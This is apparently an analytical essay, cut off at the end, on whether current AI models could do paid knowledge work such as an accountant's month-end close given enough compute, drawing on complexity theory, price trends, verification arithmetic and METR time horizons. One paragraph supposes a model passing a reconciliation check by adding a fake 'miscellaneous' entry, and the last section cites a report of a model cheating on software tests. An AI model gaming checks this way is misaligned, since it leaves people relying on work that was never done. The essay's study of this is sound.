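Whether a current model could close the accountant's books "with enough compute" depends on how much counts as enough. If compute is unlimited, the claim is only that some amount would eventually produce correct books. A stricter version requires that amount to be definite and finite, however large. The strictest requires the compute to cost no more than somebody would pay, which for this firm can't be much more than the accountant's salary.

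A smaller compute budget makes the conclusion more important and the premises harder to defend. With unlimited compute, premises 1 and 2 are almost automatically true, but they are also true of systems that nobody would call intelligent. If the budget is affordable, the conclusion would matter to employers, but a defender needs evidence about prices as well as abilities. The budget must also stay the same throughout the argument, so a defender can't assume unlimited compute to support premise 2 and then conclude in premise 5 that the model is a kind of AGI that competes with workers.

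### Unlimited compute

Transformers are the type of neural network behind current language models, and several theorems show that they are Turing-complete if nothing limits the length of their reasoning. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to output each token, so it takes the same number of steps per token whether the question is hard or easy. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results place a transformer that answers immediately within TC⁰, roughly the set of problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. Such a transformer therefore seems unable to solve many problems that require a long series of steps, each depending on the one before.

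Chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, removes this limit. Every token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so the text can serve as memory. In the proofs, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite list of rules. The transformer records each step of the machine, including the symbol written, the direction of movement and the new state, and works out the next step from the record so far.

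*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) credits Pérez and colleagues with the first formal proof that transformers are Turing-complete. Their proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have unlimited precision, which no real chip offers. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) assume precision that grows only slowly with the length of the input, and show that what a transformer can compute then depends on the number of reasoning steps. If the steps grow only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer gains little. If they grow in proportion to the input's length, it can recognise every pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result for a polynomial number of steps, with which transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer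 solves in polynomial time.

*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) comes closer to real hardware, with weights that take only three values. It shows that a transformer can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine using a number of tokens roughly proportional to *t* plus the input length. The number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the maximum number of steps, so allowing a million steps instead of a thousand roughly doubles it. This is encouraging for the argument because the simulation needs only a modest number of tokens and layers. But the proof uses a separate transformer for each Turing machine and step limit, while a frontier model is a single network that nobody built this way.

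The proofs also use hand-chosen weights. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their positive results do not directly imply that a transformer can learn to use its intermediate steps effectively. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* cites a partial answer by Jiang and colleagues, who proved Turing-completeness for transformers that an idealised learning procedure would find if given all the strings of some length. Real training is much less thorough. Real models also have limited context windows and make mistakes, and one wrong token can ruin a million-step simulation.

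For some problems, nobody can say beforehand how much compute would be "enough", or whether any amount would. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* says that its theorems about chain of thought mostly fix the number of tokens in advance, but that to handle every Turing machine, the transformer has to continue until it writes a special token that ends the computation. Turing proved that no general method can predict whether a machine will ever stop, so no general method can predict whether the transformer will ever write that token.

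Even if all the assumptions held, a transformer could run any program only in the sense that ordinary programming languages can, and somebody would still have to find the right program. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* also lists a result that "prompting is Turing complete", meaning that the right prompt can make a transformer compute anything computable. But if a prompt like this gets the model to close a company's books, the person who wrote it has already done the accountant's reasoning.

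The unlimited reading also has a worse problem. It makes the conclusion trivial, because Maudlin's look-up table would satisfy it too. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block had imagined a similar machine, which stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and replies by looking up a continuation. The unlimited reading allows even a table with about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ entries, the number needed to answer every possible 1,000-character message in a 30-symbol alphabet.

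Exhaustive search has the same problem, though it doesn't need a giant memory. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a procedure that runs every possible program at once, gives shorter programs more of the computing time, and tests each output until one passes. If some program solves the problem, the procedure does too, and it takes longer than that program by a factor that doesn't depend on the size of the problem. But the factor doubles with each extra bit in the program. For a program of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, it is around 10³⁰¹. The procedure also needs a verifier, and the firm has no automatic way to check an explanation of why travel spending doubled.

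A similar trick makes premise 1 trivial. A language model picks each token at random, weighted by probability, and in principle every token has a nonzero probability. Given unlimited attempts, even a very weak model would eventually write a perfect set of accounts. "At least some of the time" therefore means very little without a minimum success rate.

The best reply is that a frontier model needs far less search than these machines do. Suppose it produces a correct 1,000-character answer once in a thousand attempts. If a verifier can recognise a correct answer, the model needs a thousand attempts on average, whereas typing at random would need about 10¹⁴⁷⁷. It is reasonable to credit the model with intelligence for avoiding nearly all of that search. This resembles Chollet's efficiency definition of intelligence, although his is about learning.

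I think this reply answers the look-up table objection, but it also requires giving up the unlimited reading, because it makes the amount of compute part of what counts as intelligence.

It also has to hold for every piece of work. If a model's chance of success at some dull part of the close is one in 10⁵⁰, its "search" for that part is no better than Levin's.

*Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality*, a forum essay, imagines a world whose technology companies are excited about insertion sort, a simple way to sort lists. Sceptics keep naming list lengths that they say it will never handle, and they are always wrong, because insertion sort works on any list. But its running time grows with the square of the list's length. For a million items, it needs on the order of 50,000 times as many steps as a good method such as quicksort. The essay argues that memorising answers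 and working them out are equivalent given unlimited resources, so what matters is how efficiently a system turns resources into solved problems. A commenter replies that nobody needs the most efficient method, only the first one that exceeds human abilities within a reasonable budget. That is a fair reply, but it requires someone to specify what budget is reasonable.

### A finite cost

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives the finite-cost reading a formal definition. He writes the amount of each kind of work that an economy completes as

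X<sub>t</sub>(ω) = L<sub>t</sub>(ω) + Q<sub>t</sub>(ω) / α<sub>t</sub>(ω)

Here ω is a kind of work, such as reconciling bank accounts, and X is the amount of it done at time t. L is the human labour that goes into it, measured so that one person produces one unit of work per period. Q is the compute that goes into it, and α is the compute needed to produce one unit. If α is infinite, no amount of compute can do the work. Better algorithms reduce α, sometimes from infinity to a finite number. The economy has AGI when α is finite for every kind of work.

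Suppose an accountant earns $100 an hour and a unit of compute costs $1. If replacing an hour of the accountant's work takes 5,000 units of compute (α = 5,000), that hour would cost $5,000, or 50 times the accountant's wage, and the firm would keep the accountant. If α fell to 50, the hour would cost $50 and the firm would switch to compute. Accounting meets Restrepo's definition in both cases because α is finite, and he says explicitly that AGI makes automation feasible but not necessarily practical or efficient.

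This is probably the most precise statement of what the intelligence-complete argument concludes, although Restrepo's definition covers physical work too. It isn't evidence for the conclusion, because Restrepo assumes that AGI arrives and studies what would happen to wages and growth. He also assumes something very like premise 2, that enough compute can overcome any disadvantage a computer has compared with a person. In his example, a computer therapist that knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour might make up for its lack of a human touch, though perhaps at enormous expense.

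"Finite" is also a weaker condition than it sounds, since even Block's table is finite. Restrepo estimates the world's present computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and its possible long-run capacity at 10⁵⁴, so an α equivalent to 10⁶⁰ operations per second would technically satisfy his definition but could never be used in practice. He partly avoids this by requiring that people have worked out how to build the systems, which nobody has done for Block's table. A defender of the argument should add that the necessary compute must already exist. Even that condition is generous, because Restrepo puts the human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, and a machine accountant that needed a thousand times the upper figure would use all of the world's present computing capacity.

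Without a stated limit, no test can refute the finite-cost claim either. If a model closes the books for $5,000 an hour, α is finite for that close, but if it fails at that price, a defender can always say that $50,000 would have been enough. An experiment could refute the claim if the defender named a budget in advance.

Restrepo's model also shows that work can be feasible to automate long before it is affordable to automate. When compute is plentiful, firms automate each kind of work as soon as an algorithm makes it possible, but when compute is scarce, they wait until automation is worth the cost. They start with a worker's least compute-intensive tasks and automate the most compute-intensive ones only when the worker's wage has reached the cost of the compute. In that economy, AGI could exist for years while accountants still did work it was able to do.

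### A cost someone would pay

Whether a price is affordable depends on the buyer. A drug company might pay $5,000 an hour for work that saves a year of research, but the accountant's employer would not. Ideally, we would compare the price of a completed job with the wage for the same job, but most available data are on the price of answering benchmark questions.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen. They took token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 from archived web pages and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. For the estimate, they used only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The cost fell about 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, and about 11.7-fold a year on mock versions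 of AIME, a school mathematics competition. They summarise the overall fall as 5- to 10-fold a year.

For SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software, the estimate was a 4.7-fold fall, but it came from only 13 data points. The 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of nearly half, so the data are consistent with no improvement. This uncertainty matters because fixing software is closer to paid work than answering exam questions is.

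Over the same period, the cost of running the best model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both trends can be true. If the price of inference falls 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the best score costs 10 times as much as before. On GPQA Diamond, progress was about half as fast when they held cost fixed. The intelligence-complete argument has to cover the hardest parts of every job, so the rising cost at the frontier is at least as relevant as the falling cost of older abilities.

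A newer estimate is more favourable. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate compares the lowest cost, at different dates, of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill (Roodman and Bye 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

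Their example is not typical. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, reports that OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025, and that less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004. That 725-fold fall is roughly 80-fold a year, about six times the report's average rate. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor* reports that the fall slows from 66% a quarter at first to 32% after two years, which is still nearly 5-fold a year. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* cautions that such questions don't cover everything AI can do. Closing a company's books at month-end, for example, is not a multiple-choice task.

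Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower fall by a different method. He matched 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale based on benchmark scores, and estimated that the price per token for models of equal capability fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. It did not fall in the last seven months of that period. Zhu's index tracks the price per token across the whole market, whereas Roodman tracks the cheapest way to get an answer, so only Roodman's figure falls when a model needs fewer tokens.

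Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, which would be more useful here. The first version of the paper, from August 2026, reported a result, but the revised version withdraws it. The number of tokens each model used per task came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. The resulting estimates range from a steep fall to a steep rise and include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, so they can't confirm or contradict Roodman's figure.

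If these rates continued, and applied to whole jobs, they would close the 50-fold gap in the accounting example after very different lengths of time:

| Assumed fall in price | Time for $5,000 an hour to reach $100 |
|---|---|
| 13-fold a year (Roodman) | About 1.5 years |
| 10-fold a year (upper figure, Gundlach and colleagues) | About 1.7 years |
| 5-fold a year (lower figure, Gundlach and colleagues) | About 2.4 years |
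| 40% a year, per token (Zhu) | About 7.7 years |

None of these price declines helps with work that no amount of compute has yet completed. Zhu's results also raise a problem for the argument's claim about "current" models, because nearly all of the improvement came from new models entering the market, while the prices of existing models fell only about 7% a year. A machine accountant might become affordable in two years, but it would probably be a different model from the ones that exist now.

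Evidence about agents is closer to real work. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated what agents cost per hour of the human work they replace. For GPT-5, he gives about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes and $120 an hour on tasks that take two hours, so the cost per task rises from about $10 to $240. For o3, he gives $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage, which is more than a person would cost, and it still failed half of them. These models date from 2025, but the steep rise in their hourly cost near the limit of their abilities is important.

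Ord also argues that the cost burden will last. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), he reasons that reinforcement learning mostly helps models make good use of longer outputs, so users have to pay for those outputs every time. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly and that there is little data on scaling up reinforcement learning.

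Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagrees more directly with Ord's pessimism. It estimates that current frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not grown as models have improved. On this account, bills are rising because models take on longer tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person, so the models are no less competitive than before.

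The 3% figure is good evidence that many tasks are already affordable, and it suggests the invented $5,000 an hour is far too high for them. But the cost of checking could matter more than the price of compute. At a 50% success rate, each success takes two attempts on average, and someone has to be paid to work out which attempt succeeded. For a task worth $200 of a person's time, two attempts would cost about $12, while half an hour of checking by the accountant would cost $50.

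Costs are also hard to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents use far more tokens than coding chats or code-reasoning exercises, largely because an agent repeatedly feeds its accumulated context back into the model. The cost varied widely between problems and between runs. A firm that used an agent for its month-end close might have a low average bill but be unable to predict next month's.

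## What more test-time compute buys on a single task

A firm that wants a better answer to one question, such as why travel spending doubled, can use extra compute in two ways. It can let the model reason longer before answering, or run the model many times on the question and keep one answer.

Longer reasoning works because the model can build on what it has already written and correct it. With little compute, the model has to settle for the first plausible explanation, but with more it can check that explanation, for example by totaling invoices to see whether they account for an increase in spending, and try another if it fails. Reinforcement learning strengthens this behavior because attempts in which the model recovers from a mistake reach more right answers in training. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the OpenAI team behind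 a 2025 result on olympiad problems credits its breakthrough to extending the model's thinking time from seconds to hours.

Repeated attempts work because randomness in a model's output leads separate runs to try different approaches. Many systems combine repeated attempts with longer reasoning. Liu's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture* lists search, checking and pooling several samples alongside long chains of thought. Longer reasoning can raise each run's chance of success, whereas repetition only adds more runs with the same chance.

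### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, and therefore

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

With p = 2% and k = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. It takes 149 attempts to reach 95% and 228 to reach 99%. This is the simplest argument for premise 2, because a model that fails 49 times out of 50 will almost certainly produce a right answer if it is run a few hundred times.

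| Chance of success per attempt | After 100 attempts | After 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If p is zero, the formula gives zero for every k, so premise 2 can't make up for a failure of premise 1. A very small p is almost as bad in practice. If an average of one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, it takes about 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

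Average scores hide this problem. A model that scores 2% on a set of tasks might have a 2% chance on each of them, or it might always succeed on one task in fifty and never on the rest. If it gets 100 attempts at each task and needs only one success, its expected score is 87% in the first case and still 2% in the second.

Fresh runs from the same prompt are independent in the sense the formula requires, and a blind spot that every run shares just lowers p. But real work doesn't always allow fresh runs. A model can draft a hundred versions of an email to an angry supplier, but if the supplier's reply is the only test, the model gets one attempt.

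### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

The 87% is the chance that at least one of the hundred answers is right. The finance director needs a verifier to identify which one.

Suppose the firm has a check that passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. A hundred attempts at p = 2% produce, on average, two right answers and 98 wrong ones. The check passes both right answers and about five of the wrong ones, so the share of accepted answers that are right is

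0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 29%

More attempts don't raise the 29% figure, because they add right and wrong accepted answers in the same proportion. For 95% of accepted answers to be right, the check could pass only about one in 930 wrong answers. A second check with the same 5% error rate would raise the figure to 89% if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, but that is a lot to assume when both checks are runs of the same model.

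The result is worse for a task the model has no chance of solving. All hundred answers are then wrong, and a check that passes one wrong answer in twenty has a 99.4% chance of accepting at least one of them. The firm would see a plausible explanation that had passed its check, just as it would if the explanation were right.

When answers are short, a firm can skip checking them and take the most common answer across many attempts. This works if the right answer is more frequent than any particular wrong one. If some wrong answer is more frequent than the right one, extra attempts make the system more likely to choose a wrong answer.

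### The early scaling curves

Three results from 2024 established most of this, on models that are now obsolete. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown and colleagues gave an open coding model up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real software bugs and checked the fixes with the projects' own tests. The share of bugs it fixed at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

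Brown and colleagues also tested a small Llama 3 model on competition mathematics. The share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000. But when they chose one answer per problem, by voting or with a model trained to score answers, the largest improvement in the share answered correctly over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The model had produced a right answer to nearly every problem, but for most problems these methods failed to select it.

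Charlie Snell and colleagues compared ways to use a fixed amount of test-time compute. Easier questions gained more from revising one answer repeatedly, while harder ones needed more parallel search. Choosing the method to suit the question was about four times as compute-efficient as sampling many answers and keeping the best. On questions where a small model already had some success, extra test-time compute could make it outperform a model 14 times its size. On the hardest questions, extra test-time compute helped very little, and more training was a better use of compute.

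OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, showed accuracy on a mathematics competition rising by roughly the same amount each time compute was multiplied by the same factor. With one attempt per problem, o1 scored 74%. A vote among 64 attempts raised the score 9 points to 83%. Using a trained scoring model to pick the best of 1,000 attempts added another 10 points, for 93%, though that gain came from both more attempts and a better way of choosing among them. On a curve of this shape, the last few points, which separate occasional from dependable success, require far more compute.

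### Open problems with a proof checker

Mathematics now offers the cleanest test of premises 1 and 2, because a computer can check a proof. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, selected only those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The benchmark states each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a model must submit a Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation. A separate checker confirms that the proof establishes exactly that statement and adds no assumptions. The chance of accepting a wrong answer is therefore close to zero, which is ideal for repeated attempts.

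Each model got one attempt per problem, capped at $300 or 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, at a cost of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, less systematically, with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all attempts, it solved five problems at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with two problems for roughly $20,000 in the standard run.

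| Erdős problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 of the others | 0 of 172 | None |

Problems 1, 548 and 571 fit premise 2 well. Astra solves them some of the time, a computer can recognise a success, and more attempts would presumably make success nearly certain. Most of the other problems don't seem to fit. If Astra had been equally likely to solve every problem, its 14 successes in these 192 attempts would have covered about a dozen problems. They covered five, and ten of them were on just two problems.

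Astra could still have a small chance of solving the other 56 problems despite the 172 failures. If it had a 1% chance per attempt on each of them, it would still fail 172 times in a row about 18% of the time. At 1% per attempt, it would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of solving one such problem, which would cost $90,000 at $300 each. Nobody has run that experiment, and distinguishing a tiny chance from none would take many more attempts.

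Requiring a formal proof may also understate Astra's ability, since a model can find a correct argument and then run out of money translating it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case. An OpenAI model had disproved another Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the Lean library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite.

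Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by people or models by 29 October. An unreleased OpenAI model produced many of these solutions at once. The budgets aren't comparable, but this suggests that better training made it possible to solve problems that Astra had failed to solve with more attempts.

Failure on these problems doesn't directly refute premise 1. Employers don't expect a mathematician to settle a conjecture that has been open for decades, so most of the 68 lie well outside "any knowledge worker's tasks". They are useful because they clearly separate problems where repeated attempts help from problems where repetition has not helped so far.

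### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The same unreleased model produced the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October. The manuscripts cover 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute per result at the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most compute-heavy chat setting.

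According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, the results are evidence for the value of longer reasoning rather than repeated attempts, and the model may have a high chance of solving these problems on each attempt. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating the claim as unverified until others can run the model.

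The success rate is also unclear. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, so 372 would be roughly 9%, but the company published only the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland wants it to also release the problems the model failed to solve. That would especially help assess premise 1, since a list of successes can't show where the model's chances are close to zero.

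Checking has gone much more slowly than production. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, leaving 719, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results. Sutherland expects most results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious, and worries most about the majority without a Lean proof.

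Verifying those results requires an expert with a month to spare. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), written by a mathematician, describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately.

A Lean proof also needs human checking. SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote of an earlier batch of OpenAI results that the checker removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement is the problem people were asking about. The proposed Navier–Stokes proof has a related defect. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the proof's Lean code doesn't correspond to the written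 paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, which would mean that the computer checked a different proof from the one mathematicians have spent weeks reading.

### Noam Brown's argument about budgets

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on reasoning models, thinks it makes little sense to say what a model can do without giving a budget. In a June 2026 podcast interview, No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, he calls capability "a function of how much money you put into it". GPT-3 could do little more with $10 million than with $10. Recent models, in a suitable harness, can keep improving their results on some benchmarks for weeks.

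A single score is easy to inflate, because anyone can run a model five times, have a judge pick the best answer, and report a higher score for the same model. Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* proposes reporting curves of performance against compute instead, including for safety tests. Erdős problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem, shows how much a result can depend on the spending limit. Astra disproved it during the standard run for $405, because the harness had used provisional prices and allowed too much spending. Adamczewski and Bloom left the result out of Astra's score because it exceeded the $300 limit.

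Brown also believes that released models have abilities nobody has paid to discover. He gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, which OpenAI announced an internal model had disproved. Other people then got the disproof from GPT-5.5, which was already released, by asking it to list possible strategies, picking a promising one and telling it to explore further. Brown thinks an automatic procedure that explored every strategy on the list would probably have found the disproof without human help, at a cost he guesses at between $1,000 and $100,000. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi relays a similar case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable reproduced one of Astra's results in an ordinary chat window.

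This is some of the best evidence for premise 1, since it shows that a model that fails at an ordinary budget can still have a real chance of success. But in both cases the people involved already knew that a solution existed, so they knew which problem to spend the money on. With GPT-5.5 they also chose which strategy to pursue. Without that help, the search has to cover every strategy for every problem that might be solvable.

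Brown's position makes claims about current models hard to test. The only sure way to learn what a model can do in a month is to run it for a month, and OpenAI replaces its models every two or three months. He suggests extrapolating from the early part of the curve, but says there has been little research on how well that works.

Brown himself rejects the conclusion of the intelligence-complete argument. He said in June that models are not at the level where enough test-time compute would let them do all of our jobs. He places tasks between two extremes. One is a sudoku puzzle, which random guessing eventually solves because anyone can check a completed grid. The other is remembering when Abraham Lincoln was born, since someone who doesn't know the date after five seconds won't know it after a week.

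The Lincoln example does little to weaken the argument, since premise 4 allows the model to look up the date. Brown's other example is harder to answer. He wrote his PhD thesis on programs that play poker, and recent models made his algorithms about 1,000 times faster. But when he asked for a new algorithm better than any published one, the model failed, even with a lot of time. He says it lacks research taste, the ability to see which ideas are worth pursuing. He allows that it might eventually have succeeded with a more constraining harness, and he expects the weakness to shrink. The interview also predates Astra, so it is weak evidence about the best current models. Still, Brown is a leading advocate of test-time compute, and even he thinks some tasks don't respond to it.

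### Work with no cheap check

Brown's two poker requests differ in how easily someone can check the model's progress. A programmer can quickly check whether a faster program gives the same output in less time, but testing a promising idea for a new algorithm may take months. Much knowledge work is more like the new algorithm. A company that enters a market and loses money never finds out how it would have done by staying out, so it can't grade a hundred strategies and keep the best. A manager telling two colleagues that only one of them will be promoted can't restart the conversation. An editor can compare versions of a chapter, but good editors disagree, and a reader's judgement is unreliable by the fortieth version.

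People can act as verifiers, but they are slow. Experts grade the written proofs in First Proof, a test built from unpublished research problems. Adamczewski and Bloom report that its second round used thirty referees for 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. If each of the four systems had made 100 attempts at each of the ten problems, there would have been 4,000 submissions and at least 8,000 referee reports. The finance director would need 25 hours to spend fifteen minutes on each of a hundred explanations for the travel spending, which is probably longer than the accountant would need to find the real explanation.

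Longer reasoning suffers less from this, because the model can check its draft against the documents before anyone else reads it. In the 2025 Latent Space podcast episode *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown called Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that writes long reports, an "existence proof" for domains without an automatic check. It does show that reasoning models can do useful work in those domains, but Premise 2 requires dependable work. Someone who receives ten good reports and two bad ones still has to work out which are bad.

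Office work also has many partial checks, such as whether a quotation appears in its source or a bank reconciliation comes to zero. These checks remove many wrong answers with little effort, but a model that has to pass one may do so without doing the work. A bookkeeper can make any reconciliation balance by adding an entry for the difference and labelling it "miscellaneous". A model with a hundred attempts and no other check is quite likely to do the same.

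## Reliability and the length of tasks

An accountant has to get nearly everything right for weeks at a time. Closing the books takes hundreds of small steps, and one early mistake, such as loading last year's exchange rates, can make everything after it wrong. A model that gets almost every step right may therefore almost never finish the job correctly. If so, premise 2 fails for most paid work, no matter how much extra compute helps with a single question.

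Let p be the chance that a model gets one step right. Suppose that a job has n steps, that the steps are independent, and that any mistake ruins the result. Then

P(whole job right) = p<sup>n</sup>

With p = 99% and n = 100, the chance of completing the job is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. The chance is this low because a single failed step is enough to ruin the job, whereas one success in a hundred attempts is enough to solve a problem.

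| Chance of getting each step right | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Nearly 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If the close takes 1,000 steps, a model needs a per-step accuracy of 99.995%, or about one mistake in 20,000 steps, to have a 95% chance of producing correct books. Even then, its chance of completing twelve closes in a row without a mistake is only 54%.

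METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offered some support for this objection in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. This counts against premise 2 but in favor of premise 1, which is only about single steps.

The formula's assumptions are strict, though, because some mistakes don't matter and a worker can correct others before anyone relies on them. Researchers have to measure how quickly success rates actually fall as tasks get longer.

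### How METR measures the length of tasks

The usual measure is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It estimated this at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow tester. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes,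 which amounts to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / T<sub>50</sub>)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, T<sub>50</sub> is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the t at which the same curve crosses 80%.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. A tester can't create a long task by combining short ones. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, the thirty account reconciliations in the close are thirty short tasks, while working out why two of them contradict each other might be a long one.

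Horizons have grown from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in late 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in the spring, reached "at least 16 hours" at a 50% success rate and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, but more recently it doubled closer to every four.

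Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's updated time horizon estimates on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. The update includes much longer tasks than before and some open-ended ones. Models did worse on those that call for judgement, so the working-week figure applies to tasks with answers that someone can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring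 philosophical arguments.

### Why the longest readings are unreliable

METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Only five of its 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails and many that it completes. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on only a few results.

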